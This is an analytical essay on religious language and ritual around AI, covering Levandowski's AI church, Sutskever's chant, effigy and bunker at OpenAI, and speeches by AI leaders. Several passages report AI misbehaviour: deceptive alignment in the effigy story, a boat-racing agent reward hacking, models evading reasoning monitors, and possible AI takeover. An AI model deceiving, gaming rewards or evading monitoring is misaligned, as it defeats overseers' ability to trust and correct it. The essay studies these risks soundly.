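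Somebody, presumably Levandowski, later put money into the church. It had $175,172 in 2019, but Siviq's figures imply that it received one dollar and spent nothing that year. Its assets fell to zero in 2020. Recorded expenses for 2020 are only $33,674, much less than the gift to the NAACP fund, but Siviq has not fully processed that return, so the mismatch may not mean anything.

It is unclear whether the original church had any members. In September 2017, Jalopnik's *The Guy At The Center Of The Google-Uber Lawsuit* questioned whether it was more than some state filings, or even more than an idea. Two months later, TechNewsWorld counted one adherent, the Dean. Brian Wilson, a historian of American religion, told TechNewsWorld that "new religions have started with less". That is fair, but the new religions we remember later attracted followers.

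Levandowski planned to hold workshops and was writing a scripture called "The Manual", according to Patheos' *The Church of Artificial Intelligence Develops Its Theology* (2017). The book does not seem to have been published. As Dean, he also had the power to appoint the board.

The "couple thousand people" of 2023 are hard to assess because Levandowski is the only source for them. According to Business Insider, he said they were trying to build a "spiritual connection" with AI. That description could equally fit a mailing list, but Gizmodo's retelling described them as a congregation, and Epstein's said they were joining in "a kind of worship".

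### What Levandowski taught

Levandowski's doctrine is mostly an argument about how to treat something much more powerful than yourself. He told Wired that machines smarter than people are "guaranteed" to come. He defended calling such a machine a god on the grounds that no other word would suit something a billion times more intelligent than the cleverest person. This is another case of godlike power without anything supernatural, since he did not mean a god who makes lightning or causes hurricanes.

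Levandowski called the singularity the "Transition". The church's website, as quoted in the same forum post, promised a "peaceful and respectful transition" in which people would go from running the planet alone to running it together with machines. He therefore did not go as far as wanting AI to replace humanity.

Levandowski thought such a machine would be too strong for anyone to control by force, so people could only choose how to treat it before it took over. "Do you want to be a pet or livestock?" he asked. People feed and groom their pets, he reasoned, but they are less generous to an animal that bites. He also compared the machine to a troubled child, whom parents should encourage and let play with others rather than lock up. If people are aggressive towards it, he said, it is unlikely to be friendly "when the tables are turned". He hoped the machine would see humans as its "beloved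 elders" and let them keep some rights, according to The Hustle's *Anthony Levandowski wants to start a futuristic religion… seriously*.

This argument's weak point is its assumption that the machine will treat people as they treat it. People resent cruelty and feel grateful for kindness because they evolved to, and a machine need not have either reaction. If it does, that will be because of how people built and trained it, so its builders have options other than deferring to it or restraining it.

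Gizmodo's writer also pointed out that parents respond to a difficult child by setting boundaries and getting expert advice, not by worshipping the child. Levandowski's analogy may support treating AI systems decently, but not devotion to them. It is also doubtful that devotion adopted to get better treatment would impress something a billion times smarter than us.

Levandowski's vision is bleak for a religion. He hoped people would be well-kept pets, not the immortals Kurzweil promised, and he admitted that even kindness "may not work out". He did not assume, as the young Yudkowsky had, that a superhuman mind would be good, so he wanted to treat it with respect as a precaution. This puts his church closest to Wojcik's avertive type, in which believers try to prevent catastrophe.

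### Faith, provocation or distraction?

Observers have explained the church in three ways: Levandowski believed in it, he wanted to provoke people, or he was using it to deal with his legal troubles.

The dates are the best evidence against the legal explanation. He filed the papers about seventeen months before Waymo went to court, so he can't have founded the church as a response to the case. But he may well have used it as one. Josh Crandall, a technology analyst, suggested to TechNewsWorld that it might be "a diversionary tactic" to complicate the lawsuit. It is hard to see how a church would complicate a dispute about stolen files. Gizmodo's version is more plausible: talking about the church let Levandowski avoid the lawsuit while keeping his name associated with AI. He spent three hours with Wired and refused to answer any questions about the case. (Gizmodo added that the religion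 might help with an insanity plea, which seems to have been a joke.)

This explains the interview better than the church, and it doesn't explain the revival. A court sentenced Levandowski to 18 months in prison in 2020, but Donald Trump pardoned him in January 2021, almost three years before he announced that the church was back.

The church does not look like a way for Levandowski to enrich himself, either. He said he would take no salary, and $175,172 was little money for someone who had reportedly made hundreds of millions. He then gave the money to an unrelated charity.

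Provocation explains Levandowski's style better than his behaviour. He is good at quotable lines, and told Wired that "the idea needs to spread before the technology". But a provocateur would presumably have publicized the church. Levandowski said nothing publicly about it for two years, and journalists found it without his help.

Those two years of silence are some of the better evidence that he was sincere. Wired also reported that he had made it "absolutely clear" that choosing a church over a company or a think tank was no prank. His statement after closing the church also suggests sincerity, as does his return to the idea in 2023, when he had less to gain.

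An unnamed engineer, a former friend of Levandowski, told Wired that he had a "very weird motivation about robots taking over the world", and that he wanted to control the world himself and saw robots as the way to do it. People cite this account as evidence of his sincerity. Someone with that ambition may take powerful AI very seriously, but wanting to use AI to control the world is nearly the opposite of worshipping it.

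Levandowski probably believed the forecast and probably meant the church as a serious way to prepare for it, but he doesn't seem to have put much work into the church. Candi Cann, a scholar of comparative religion, described it to Live Science as more of "a religious worldview" than a religion. She also warned that any speculation about his motives rested on a mission statement from a single document. The later interview gave observers more of his statements to interpret, but hardly any more evidence of what he had done.

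### A less mystical church

By 2023 the church's aims had become more civic. Levandowski now wanted to help people understand AI and to give more of them a say in how society uses it, according to CathNews' *Former Google engineer’s AI church* (2023). Gizmodo called the new message "a little less mystical".

Levandowski's description of AI had changed much less. He said people were creating things that can "see everything, be everywhere, know everything" and might guide us "in a way that normally you would call God". He kept the word "church" because he thought AI would meet many of the expectations people have of religion, according to DailyAI's *Levandowski relaunches his “Way of the Future” AI church* (2023).

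The newer aims are hard to reconcile with the older doctrine. In 2017 Levandowski said the machine's rise was inevitable and its power would be beyond human control, so people could decide only how respectfully to treat it. Giving the public a say makes sense only if people can still influence what gets built or how it is used. He may have changed his mind, or he may have found it easier to persuade people to participate than to submit. When he announced the newer aims, millions of people were using chatbots, so a campaign to help them understand AI had a much larger potential audience than in 2015.

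### How far does one founder represent AI developers?

Way of the Future is weak evidence about what AI developers generally believe. An essay published by the University of Chicago Divinity School describes Levandowski as one of thousands of AI specialists with grandiose visions of the future, but he is the only one reported to have incorporated a church to worship AI. He also worked on self-driving vehicles and has never run a company trying to build AGI.

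The church's lack of members might be weak evidence against the idea that AI worship is common. After 2017, anyone in Silicon Valley who wanted to worship a future AI knew of a church for it, and there is no record of many people joining. But the church offered nothing to attend, its founder was in disgrace, and ambitious researchers might have worried that joining would hurt their careers.

On the four grades of evidence, Way of the Future has an organisation and a stated doctrine but no rituals. Worship is its most unusual feature and the one that spread least. Other people in AI share Levandowski's belief that superhuman machines are inevitable, without needing a church to hold it. That belief could affect how much risk people accept more than the word "Godhead" does, because people who think nobody can stop a machine from taking charge have little reason to try.

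## What happened in the "feel the AGI" rituals at OpenAI?

Ilya Sutskever, then chief scientist of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, led some of its employees in what looked like rituals. He had become known for a 2012 image-recognition system that he helped build as a student of Geoffrey Hinton and that set off the current boom in AI. He co-founded OpenAI three years later. In 2022 and 2023, according to people who worked with him, he led a chant, burned an effigy and talked about moving his colleagues into a bunker.

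Many articles repeat these stories, but nearly all of them rely on one reporter, Karen Hao, and on anonymous sources.

### The chant

Sutskever often said "Feel the AGI" at work before he led employees in chanting it at OpenAI's 2022 holiday party, held at the California Academy of Sciences in San Francisco. Hao and Charlie Warzel reported the phrase in The Atlantic in November 2023, in the article in which three employees compared him to a spiritual leader. They explained it as a reference to the idea that OpenAI was close to its goal. Employees also made a "Feel the AGI" emoji for the company's Slack.

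Hao gave a fuller explanation a few days later to Hendrix (2023), in *The Saga at OpenAI*. Sutskever would tell colleagues that they were building a "human-loving super intelligence", that "It will love us, we will love it", and that this would bring humanity to nirvana. The refrain was his shorthand for all of that. On this account it expresses a hope of salvation, which is a good deal more than saying that the project is nearly finished. (The interview transcript prints the phrase as "fuel the AGI", which would make it an instruction to work harder.)

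Reports differ on where the chanting took place. Machine Learning Times quotes Will Douglas Heaven of MIT Technology Review, who wrote in 2025 that Sutskever "is said to have led chants" at team meetings. Heaven did not name a source. If he is right, chanting was a habit at work, whereas The Atlantic described it only at one evening party.

### The effigy

Hao describes the burning of the effigy in her book *Empire of AI* (2025). In September 2022, OpenAI's senior staff went on a retreat to Tenaya Lodge, a resort near Yosemite National Park. Sutskever had commissioned a wooden figure from a local artist. He told the group that it represented an AI that OpenAI had built and believed to be good, but then discovered was lying. He said OpenAI's duty would be to destroy such an AI, and he set the figure on fire.

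The Atlantic's 2023 version, as retold in Business Insider's *OpenAI's Ilya Sutskever once burned a wooden effigy* (2023), differs in two ways: the burning took place at a leadership retreat "earlier this year", meaning 2023, and the figure represented "unaligned" AI. One of the dates may be wrong, or they may both be right, since a retelling of the book mentions burnings at two retreats.

The burning of the effigy in September 2022 was more likely a lesson for everyone there than a rebuke to staff who wanted to sell more products. The quarrel between those staff and colleagues who wanted to slow down had hardly begun. The success of ChatGPT, which OpenAI released that November, later divided the two groups.

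The difference between the two meanings is larger than it looks, because a plainly unaligned AI is easy to oppose, while the AI in the book's version seems fine. Safety researchers call this case deceptive alignment, and they worry about it because a system that behaves well only while people are watching can pass the same tests as a safe one. The company would have to destroy what seemed to be its greatest success. If Sutskever wanted colleagues to be ready to do that, it made sense to ask them before they had built such a system.

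### The bunker

The bunker remark comes from a meeting with new researchers in the summer of 2023. Slashdot's *Is the Altruistic OpenAI Gone?* quotes the scene from an extract of Hao's book. Sutskever began a sentence with "Once we all get into the bunker", and a researcher interrupted to ask what bunker he meant. Sutskever replied, "We're definitely going to build a bunker before we release AGI," and added that going in would be optional.

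According to Hetzner and Ivanova (2025), in *OpenAI ex-chief scientist planned for a doomsday bunker*, his reason was that governments all over the world would want such a powerful technology, so its scientists would need protection. A commenter on the LessWrong post *AI 117 OpenAI Buys Device Maker IO* reads the remark similarly, as a plan for the turmoil of the transition rather than a defence against the AGI itself. This reading seems right, and the Manhattan Project kept its physicists behind a fence in the New Mexico desert for related reasons.

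The religious interpretation comes from the researcher who interrupted. The researcher told Hao that some people, including Sutskever, believed that building AGI would bring about a rapture: "Literally, a rapture." Many American evangelicals believe that in the rapture Christ will take believers up to heaven, usually before the worst of the end times. The word is the researcher's, not Sutskever's. It is also hard to reconcile with the bunker, because people who expect to be in heaven by then don't need a shelter. Perhaps the researcher meant only that Sutskever expected everything to change at once.

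The remark is more about risk than religion. Sutskever apparently expected the release of AGI to be dangerous enough that his own colleagues might want to hide, and he was discussing what to do before the release, not whether to go ahead with it. He offered shelter only to his colleagues. But by then he was also spending half his time on safety, after years of working mostly on making AI more capable, and people around him thought he was more excited and more afraid than ever.

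### How good is the reporting?

Hao has a lot of sources. The 2023 article drew on ten current and former employees, and the 2025 extract on more than 90. PPC Land's *Inside the mind of AI's most powerful CEO* reports over 150 interviews for her book, but she could have interviewed many people more than once.

These totals are for whole investigations, and the individual scenes rely on far fewer people. The Atlantic attributed the effigy to two people "familiar with the event", who may not have been there. One researcher who was present described the bunker exchange, and two other sources confirmed that Sutskever commonly mentioned a bunker. The claim about the rapture is one person's opinion of what other people believed. Hinton, Hao's best source, let her use his name, but he made the least colourful claim, that Sutskever had come to believe AGI was imminent.

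Al-Sibai's *OpenAI's Top Scientist Wanted to "Build a Bunker Before We Release AGI"* describes Hao's two other sources as witnesses to the exchange, but Hao did not write that. A reader who saw only the later article would think that three people had heard the famous sentence.

The sources had good reasons for staying anonymous. Many sources for Hao's first profile of OpenAI, *The Messy, Secretive Reality behind OpenAI's Bid to Save the World* (2020), insisted on anonymity because they were not authorised to speak or feared retaliation, according to a passage quoted in the forum post *Any response from OpenAI (or EA in general) about the Technology Review*. But anonymity also hides their motives. The Atlantic published the chant and the effigy two days after OpenAI's board, with Sutskever's support, had removed Sam Altman as chief executive. Anybody who wanted Altman back had a reason to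 make Sutskever sound strange, and Hao told Hendrix that it was unclear who was driving the stories in the press at the time. It is somewhat reassuring that she still included the effigy story in a book published eighteen months later, when the fight was over.

Nobody involved has given a useful reply. OpenAI did not immediately answer Business Insider, and neither OpenAI nor Sutskever answered Hetzner and Ivanova, but both requests came outside working hours, so the silence means very little. Before the book came out, Altman wrote that OpenAI had cooperated with two other authors, and he complained that some people were intent on "twisting things". He did not name Hao or dispute any of these scenes. Sutskever does not seem to have denied them publicly.

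In the interview *Karen Hao on the Empire of AI, AGI evangelists*, Hao treats AGI as an ideology and OpenAI as its chief evangelist. A reporter with that view will notice chants and may leave out routine technical meetings. She was also using religious vocabulary before the rituals, and was already writing about scripture at OpenAI in 2020. None of this suggests that she made anything up. In *Karen Hao* (2026), an interview reposted by the blog Prophecy Update, she says she felt vindicated by the evidence in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman, but she was talking about her reporting on the company in general.

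The chant and the effigy probably happened much as she describes them, and Sutskever probably talked about a bunker more than once, but it is much less certain what he meant by it all.

### How ritual binds a group

Émile Durkheim's *The Elementary Forms of Religious Life* (1912) is the classic sociological account of what such gatherings do. It relied on reports about Aboriginal Australian clans, who lived in small scattered groups for much of the year and came together for ceremonies. When a crowd shouts and moves together, each person's excitement feeds everyone else's, until people feel that an outside force has taken hold of them. Durkheim called this collective effervescence. He thought the force was real but came from the group itself, and that the participants credited it to whatever emblem was in front of them, which then became sacred. The feeling wears off, so the group has to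 keep meeting to renew it.

This account fits "feel the AGI" very well. AGI did not exist in 2022, but people at the party could feel the excitement of a room full of clever colleagues shouting the same words, and they could easily have mistaken that excitement for a sense that AGI was near. If so, the chant could have made them more confident in the forecast without giving them any evidence for it.

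The sociologist Randall Collins turned Durkheim's idea into a more exact model in *Interaction Ritual Chains* (2004). In his model, a ritual needs people in the same place, a boundary that keeps outsiders out, a common focus of attention and a shared mood. Attention and mood then strengthen each other as people fall into a rhythm. If the ritual works, members feel solidarity and gain confidence and drive, which Collins calls emotional energy. They also come away with symbols of the group and get angry at anyone who disrespects those symbols. Collins writes of chains because people look for encounters that will give them this energy again.

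A closed retreat where senior staff watch a fire has everything on Collins's list, and the holiday party has most of it. The Slack emoji would be a symbol that reminds people of one gathering until the next. Hao told Hendrix that Sutskever used emoji so freely that employees called him the "chief emoji officer".

But Collins also applied his model to smoking and small talk, so a gathering can fit it without being religious. It is also unclear how well the rituals worked. Hao's sources described Sutskever, but not how the people chanting with him felt. Within a year of the party, the company had split into hostile factions. Either the rituals did not bind people very strongly, or they bound people who disagreed about what they were chanting for. The second is quite possible. The anthropologist David Kertzer argued in *Ritual, Politics, and Power* (1988) that ritual is useful to organisations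 because it can produce solidarity among people who do not share beliefs. An engineer who wanted to ship products and a researcher who feared extinction could both sincerely shout "feel the AGI".

### The charter, the pay scale and the vote

OpenAI also kept up the shared belief in more routine ways than its annual party, several of which Hao described in her 2020 profile. Employees voted every year on when AGI would arrive. Most of them saw the vote as a fun way to bond, and their estimates varied widely, but half the lab bet that AGI would arrive within 15 years. The vote let people disagree about the date but was less suited to anyone who thought AGI would never arrive.

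The central text was OpenAI's 2018 charter. In it, OpenAI stated its mission, that AGI should benefit all of humanity, and said it would consider the mission fulfilled if its work helped someone else achieve this. Slashdot's *The Messy, Secretive Reality Behind OpenAI's Bid To Save the World* (2020), which summarizes Hao's profile, repeats her description of the charter as "so sacred that employees' pay is tied to how well they adhere to it". Greg Brockman, then the chief technology officer, recited the charter to Hao "like scripture".

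According to the profile, OpenAI linked pay to expectations about the charter that rose with seniority. Employees at a lower level had to understand and internalise it, those further up had to keep their teams' projects consistent with it, and the most senior had to uphold it, improve it and hold others to it. This is stronger evidence of a shared creed than the chant, because a sceptic could join in a chant at a party but would have found it harder to get through every pay review without at least appearing to accept the charter.

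Still, many companies rate employees against a list of corporate values. "Sacred" and "scripture" are Hao's words, and The Next Web's *OpenAI’s flagging techno-utopianianism exposes tensions between business and public benefits* (2020) relied on them when it described the charter as having a "quasi-religious quality", so it is not independent evidence. Brockman had helped write the charter, which is a more ordinary reason for knowing it by heart.

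Hiring had some of the same effect, partly because people who thought AGI was a fantasy would have little reason to apply. Hao told Hendrix that some people joined because they believed the non-profit that controlled OpenAI made it fundamentally different from other technology companies, and would stop it from selling products if necessary. Others joined for the products. OpenAI's *Culture and values*, a list of company values that accompanies its office design guidelines, puts "AGI focus" first and describes anything that does not foster safe, beneficial AGI as "out of scope".

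The charter bound the employees more tightly than it bound the company. Its most striking promise was that if a safety-conscious rival came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing and help. The details were to be worked out case by case, but a typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of the rival succeeding within two years. Tech Brew reports that notes by Dario Amodei, who then worked at OpenAI and now runs Anthropic, show that he argued for this clause. It was also his main safety demand when Microsoft invested in 2019.

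In April 2026 Altman published five new principles. ChatAI's *OpenAI Rewrites Its Founding Principles for the First Time in Eight Years* (2026) says that they replace the charter and mention AGI twice, compared with twelve times in the charter. They also drop the promise to help a rival, according to Demystify's *OpenAI Rewrote Its Charter for a World That Already Changed* (2026). Religions also revise their texts, but seldom because one leader has published a new version, so the charter looks more like a company policy that some employees took very seriously.

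### Worship, joke or safety lesson?

The case that the rituals were worship depends heavily on Sutskever himself. He reportedly spoke of a superintelligence that would love us and lead us to nirvana, and colleagues thought he was acting like a spiritual leader. Hao told Hendrix that Sutskever had always believed things "with a religious fervor". But her example was that as a student he did one-handed handstand push-ups when a research idea excited him, which suggests that the fervour came before any doctrine about AGI. She also described him as a gentle soul.

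The evidence that the rituals were jokes is stronger for everyone else. The chant took place at a party, the emoji was an office joke, and the annual vote was a sweepstake. But people can joke about something and also mean it. Brockman was serious about getting married when he held his wedding in OpenAI's offices in 2019, with Sutskever officiating and a robotic hand as a joke ring bearer.

The burning of the effigy is easier to read as a safety lesson than as worship of AI. That reading explains the story Sutskever told about the figure without assuming any hidden theology, and it fits with how he was increasingly spending his time. Burning an effigy of an AI would also be an odd way to worship AI. The religious reading can't be ruled out, though, since believers have often destroyed false gods out of loyalty to the true one, and Sutskever may have been burning an AI that lies to honour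 one that loves us.

The refrain had a safety meaning for other people too. Jan Leike, who ran OpenAI's long-term safety team with Sutskever, resigned in May 2024 and publicly criticised the company for putting products ahead of safety. In the same statement he told his former colleagues to "learn to feel the AGI" and to act with the seriousness their work demanded. He was asking them to be careful with the technology, which is nearly the opposite of what the cheerful, unattributed chant at the party conveyed.

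Sutskever may well have had something like a religious hope, although the evidence is second-hand. There is evidence that the employees who chanted with him took part in a ritual, but hardly any that they shared a doctrine.

### Other laboratories

Comparable practices at other companies are harder to judge because reporters have covered OpenAI far more. Observers who spend time with AI developers may eventually provide better evidence than former employees' memories. One of them is the writer Jasmine Sun, whom the careers charity 80,000 Hours interviewed about her work. She goes to parties in San Francisco, interviews people from the different factions and calls her work an anthropology of disruption.

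In August 2025, about 200 people gathered in a San Francisco warehouse for a mock funeral, with eulogies, for Claude 3 Sonnet, a model that Anthropic had retired. It was the best-known AI ceremony of that year, and it took place outside the AI companies. Wired reported that the model's fans organized it.

The nearest equivalent at Anthropic is fairly mild. Every two weeks or so, Amodei speaks to the whole company about its strategy and where AI is going, usually from a document of a few pages. Employees call this the "Dario Vision Quest". Amodei told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in 2026 that he had tried to resist the name because it sounded as if he was going off to smoke peyote. The talks have most of Collins's ingredients for a ritual, but a great many companies hold similar meetings.

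## What do AI leaders mean when they speak of gods, demons and salvation?

The public learned of Sutskever's hopes for a loving superintelligence second-hand, from his colleagues. Other leaders have used religious or uncanny language about AI in public speeches, interviews and essays, so there is much less doubt about what they said. It is harder to tell what they meant, partly because they had different purposes. Some were warning, some were recruiting or selling, some wanted to convey awe, and some were stating a belief.

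### Musk's demon

On 24 October 2014, Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX, told an audience at MIT that "with artificial intelligence we are summoning the demon". He then described stories in which a man with a pentagram and holy water is sure he can control the demon but turns out to be wrong. Kedmey (2014), in *Elon Musk warns artificial intelligence is like ‘summoning the demon’*, interpreted this as a warning that AI could escape its inventors' control.

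Musk used the demon only to illustrate a point he had already made in plain words. According to the transcript from CSER, a Cambridge research centre that studies existential risks, he had just guessed that AI was probably our biggest existential threat and said he was increasingly inclined to favour regulatory oversight, perhaps at the international level.

Musk also used other images for the same point. The Register (2014) reported that he had compared AI to nuclear weapons on Twitter and that in June he had told CNBC, citing the *Terminator* films, that he invested in AI to keep an eye on it. When a speaker makes the same claim with different images, the images are probably metaphors.

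### Recruiting and selling

Sam Altman's best-known remark about religion is not about AI. In a 2013 blog post, Altman, in *Successful people*, passed on a saying he had heard from Qi Lu, a technology executive: successful people create companies, more successful people create countries, and the most successful create religions. Altman added that the best founders are on a mission to create "something closer to a religion", and find at some point that a company is the easiest way to do it. (One reader replied that the most successful people create lifeforms.)

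Altman wrote this as advice for start-ups, two years before OpenAI existed. He drew the lesson that big companies seldom come from "pivots", in which founders drop their first idea for a different one. A founder can hold this theory of how to build a following without believing any particular doctrine. That makes Altman's later religious language harder to interpret, because someone who thinks great companies resemble religions has a reason to talk that way whether or not he is a believer.

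Altman's phrase "magic intelligence in the sky" comes from a 2023 interview with the Financial Times. The full answer, which Today in the Markets reposted, is about OpenAI's confusing range of products. Altman said ChatGPT, the software for developers and the new app store were only "channels into our one single product", the magic intelligence. He was also raising money. Microsoft had invested $10 billion that year and he hoped for more, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's big goal is "magic intelligence in the sky"*. The phrase is a sales pitch, and "the sky" may just be a play on cloud computing.

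Altman was describing a product, but his phrase sounds much more devout out of context. A news feature that Value the Markets reposted as *AI Apocalypse* puts it beside Geoffrey Hinton's warning about AI, "It really is godlike", as examples of language that people once reserved for the divine.

Calling AI "godlike" also claims less than calling it a god. *ASI as the New God* (Uyar, 2024) compares seven traditional attributes of God with what a superintelligence might have. Its computing ability would be a limited counterpart to omnipotence, and its access to data a limited counterpart to omniscience. But it could create only virtual worlds, and it would have no inherent moral authority. Hinton's comparison depends only on power and knowledge, and his warnings imply that he doesn't trust the machine to be good.

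Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, used religious language to criticize his competitors. In a 2024 interview quoted in Entrepreneur's *Mark Zuckerberg Sounds Off on Developing AI*, he said that nobody should hoard AI. He then said it was "a pretty big turnoff" when people in the industry talk about building "one true AI", "almost as if they think they're creating God or something". He did not name anyone, though Musk had said the year before that Google's co-founder Larry Page wanted a "digital god".

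Zuckerberg's remarks suggest that such talk was common enough to annoy him. But ITPro's *‘I find it a pretty big turnoff’* points out that he was also promoting Meta's openly available models against rivals who kept theirs closed. The phrase "one true AI" was an effective way to disparage those closed models. By July 2025 he was pursuing superintelligence himself and had become more cautious about giving away the most powerful models, according to Fortune (2025). He had objected to a single all-knowing AI under one company's control, but apparently not to building something far more intelligent than people.

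### Clark's creature

Jack Clark, a former journalist who co-founded Anthropic, gave the most vivid of these speeches at a conference in Berkeley. Clark (2025), in *Import AI 431*, recalls lying in bed as a child, afraid of shapes that turned out to be clothes on a chair. With AI, he says, we turn on the light and find "a real and mysterious creature". He likens AI to the pile of clothes and says he is "sure it is coming to life".

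Clark's evidence was more ordinary. Anthropic's latest model showed many more signs of situational awareness than earlier ones, and sometimes behaved as though it knew it was a tool. AI systems were starting to write some of the code for their successors. He also described a 2016 experiment at OpenAI, in which he and Dario Amodei trained an AI to play a boat-racing game for points. It never finished the race, because it could score more by circling endlessly through the same target, hitting walls and catching fire. Clark thinks today's chatbots have the same problem, since they learn to maximise an imperfect measure of being helpful.

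Clark openly took his imagery from fairy tales. The speech's most religious claim is that "you are guaranteed to lose if you believe the creature isn't real", which seems to make belief a condition of being saved. But it also has an ordinary meaning, that people who see no danger won't prepare for it. His proposals were ordinary too. He wanted AI companies to listen to the public, and the public to force them to publish data on jobs, mental health and misaligned systems.

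### Pachocki's alien

Jakub Pachocki, who succeeded Sutskever as OpenAI's chief scientist, uses "alien" in a fairly technical sense in his 6 September essay *An Alien Mind* (Pachocki, 2026). He means that machine intelligence comes from a different process than human intelligence, so nobody can assume that a machine has human principles or will apply them to new situations as a person would.

Under the heading "Teaching machines to love", Pachocki's essay distinguishes goal alignment, whether an AI tries to do what somebody asked, from value alignment, whether it keeps to good principles when its instructions are unclear or the situation is unfamiliar. He writes that an AI with the right values would act with honesty, integrity and "love for humanity". Sutskever reportedly told colleagues that superintelligence would love us. Pachocki treats love as something engineers must train into a system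 and don't yet know how to train reliably.

Pachocki explains how the two main methods of controlling a model's behavior fail. Developers can reward a model for following a written specification, but this is brittle in situations the training did not cover. They can also try to bring out the well-behaved characters a model has learned from human writing, but with enough training on difficult tasks, the model may learn to make its good-sounding thoughts fit the goal. OpenAI checks for this mainly by monitoring the model's written reasoning, a method he says is becoming less reliable. He concludes that no laboratory has solved these problems well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer.

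Replacing "alien" with "unfamiliar" and "love" with "concern for people's welfare" would leave the argument just as strong. The same substitution would ruin Clark's speech as a speech, but most of his argument would still hold.

### Telling metaphor from belief

To judge whether speakers mean a claim, we can ask whether they repeat it in private, stand by it when questioned, and act on it even when doing so hurts their own interests. These are better tests than the tone in which they say it.

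What AI leaders say in private is useful evidence of what they mean, because a metaphor chosen to move an audience has less point without one. Pachocki recalls that when OpenAI got its first promising results with reasoning models in mid-2023, he and his colleague Szymon Sidor spent the night at the office trying to take in that they would see machines smarter than themselves in their lifetimes. Clark says he has often phoned Amodei early in the morning or late at night to say "I am worried that you continue to be right". Both men chose to publish these stories, which makes them weaker evidence than a leaked message would be. In the stories, they talk or think about forecasts for AI and don't mention creatures, aliens or gods.

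Clark's speech is the best example of questioning. An audience member asked whether it mattered to him that AI systems were truly self-aware. He answered that this was "not load-bearing at all", because a system that only plays the part of a person would be just as hard to explain and predict. This is a large concession, since he had just said that AI was coming to life. It also leaves a gap in his argument that AI systems are increasingly self-aware and "therefore" will surely start to think for themselves about how they want to be designed. If the self-awareness may be an act, he needs another reason to expect this.

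Clark (2026), in *Import AI 443*, compares visiting Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, to finding "a hundred thousand aliens" deep in conversation. His awe is probably sincere, though it doesn't depend on the agents literally being aliens.

What people sacrifice for their beliefs is weaker evidence of sincerity when they run AI companies. Someone who believes in AGI and someone who only wants to get rich will both build it, so their behaviour shows what they believe only when belief and self-interest conflict. A year after warning about demons, Musk co-founded OpenAI, and he later started his own AI company. He may have sincerely feared AI and thought the world needed a more careful person developing it, or he may have wanted to own a powerful AI himself.

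Pachocki's case is mixed. He promises that OpenAI will unilaterally stop scaling if necessary, which would be expensive, and Altman said that week that the company was already slowing parts of its development (International Business Times, *OpenAI Releases Its Latest Model*, 2026). Pachocki and Amodei also joined more than a thousand researchers in signing a statement that asks governments to coordinate a brake on self-improving AI (Parekh, *AI*, 2026), though signing requires little sacrifice. But Pachocki writes that OpenAI is steering its research towards self-improving AI because he sees no other way to stay at the frontier, even though he doubts that speeding up is the right choice for researchers as a group.

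By these tests, Clark and Pachocki do seem to expect machines that exceed human abilities, and to be worried about it. But there is no good evidence that any of the speakers discussed so far thinks such a machine would literally be a god or a demon.

### Amodei's case against prophets

Amodei, who runs Anthropic, has made some of the largest promises about AI and some of the most explicit objections to religious talk about it. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024), he explained that he had until then said little about AI's benefits partly to avoid grandiosity. He was often put off by public figures who talk as if it were their mission to bring about the world after AGI single-handedly, "like a prophet leading their people to salvation". He thought it dangerous to view "practical technological goals in essentially religious terms".

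He then made a prediction as ambitious as most prophecies. He imagined a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", meaning millions of copies of an AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and works at 10 to 100 times human speed. He thought this could produce 50 to 100 years of biological progress in five to ten years.

He starts from the claim that a few discoveries, perhaps one a year, drive most progress in biology. The same small group of researchers often makes several of them, which suggests that skill matters more than luck. Many of these discoveries could also have been made earlier. Scientists had known about CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise that they could use it to edit genes. If a lack of talent is what limits discovery, much more talent might speed it up tenfold. He doubts that a hundredfold increase is possible, because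 experiments on living things take time and some have to wait for the results of others.

From this he infers that infectious disease would nearly disappear, cancer would fall by 95% or more, most mental illness would be curable, and the human lifespan would double to about 150. By then medicine might be adding more than a year to life expectancy each year, so many people alive today could live as long as they liked. He is less sure about poverty. His "dream scenario" is that developing countries grow by 20% a year, which would bring sub-Saharan Africa to China's present income per head within a decade.

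Amodei sees no strong reason to think that AI naturally favours democracy. He hopes that democracies can gain a lasting lead in AI and create an "eternal 1991", in which Francis Fukuyama's prediction of a final triumph for liberal democracy comes true. This is literally an end-of-history belief, though Amodei points out that the prediction has not come true so far and says people would have to fight for this outcome.

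The investor Albert Wenger, on his blog Continuations, reads Dario Amodei's essay "Machines of Loving Grace" as a hope for salvation under a veneer of numbers and footnotes, and sees in it humanity's old desire for a god to rule it. His criticism fits a few passages well but fits the essay as a whole rather poorly. The title supports him a little, since it comes from Richard Brautigan's poem about people "all watched over" by such machines. So does one of Amodei's guesses about the economy, in which AI systems hand out resources to humans according to what the systems think makes sense to reward, which is quite close to providence. But elsewhere Amodei doesn't want governments to hand economic policy to AI or courts to replace judges with it, and he leaves most of the political work to people.

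Amodei's second long essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, is about the dangers of AI, and in it he directs his complaint at pessimists. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, dates the essay to 26 January 2026. Amodei wants to avoid "doomerism", by which he means both thinking that doom is inevitable and thinking about AI risk "in a quasi-religious way". In a footnote, he says that prophecies of salvation and of doom are unhelpful for basically the same reasons.

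Amodei is frightened of AI himself, but he objects to the certainty of some pessimists. They argue that training an AI on many different tasks will teach it that power is useful for all of them, so it will inevitably try to take over. Amodei thinks they mistake a vague argument about incentives for a proof. In his company's experience, models are psychologically more complicated than this, and learn a range of humanlike characters from their training text. He thinks this is dangerous too, because a model might absorb stories about machines rebelling, or reach some bizarre moral conclusion, and a sufficiently capable one could act on it. His criticism of the pessimists is close to Cegłowski's warning about long chains of abstract reasoning, except that Amodei still ends up worried.

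Zvi, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, objects that Amodei is "striking down anyone who speaks too plainly". This seems fair, because Amodei names none of the people he has in mind, so readers can't check whether they lacked evidence or were only too blunt. As Jones found with the word "apocalyptic", a religious label can discredit an idea without anyone having to answer it. The label also fits poorly with what Amodei's own staff say. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills every human within the next decade at more than one in ten, according to Parekh. Amodei's standard should allow this estimate because it is a probability, but it is hardly less alarming than a prophecy.

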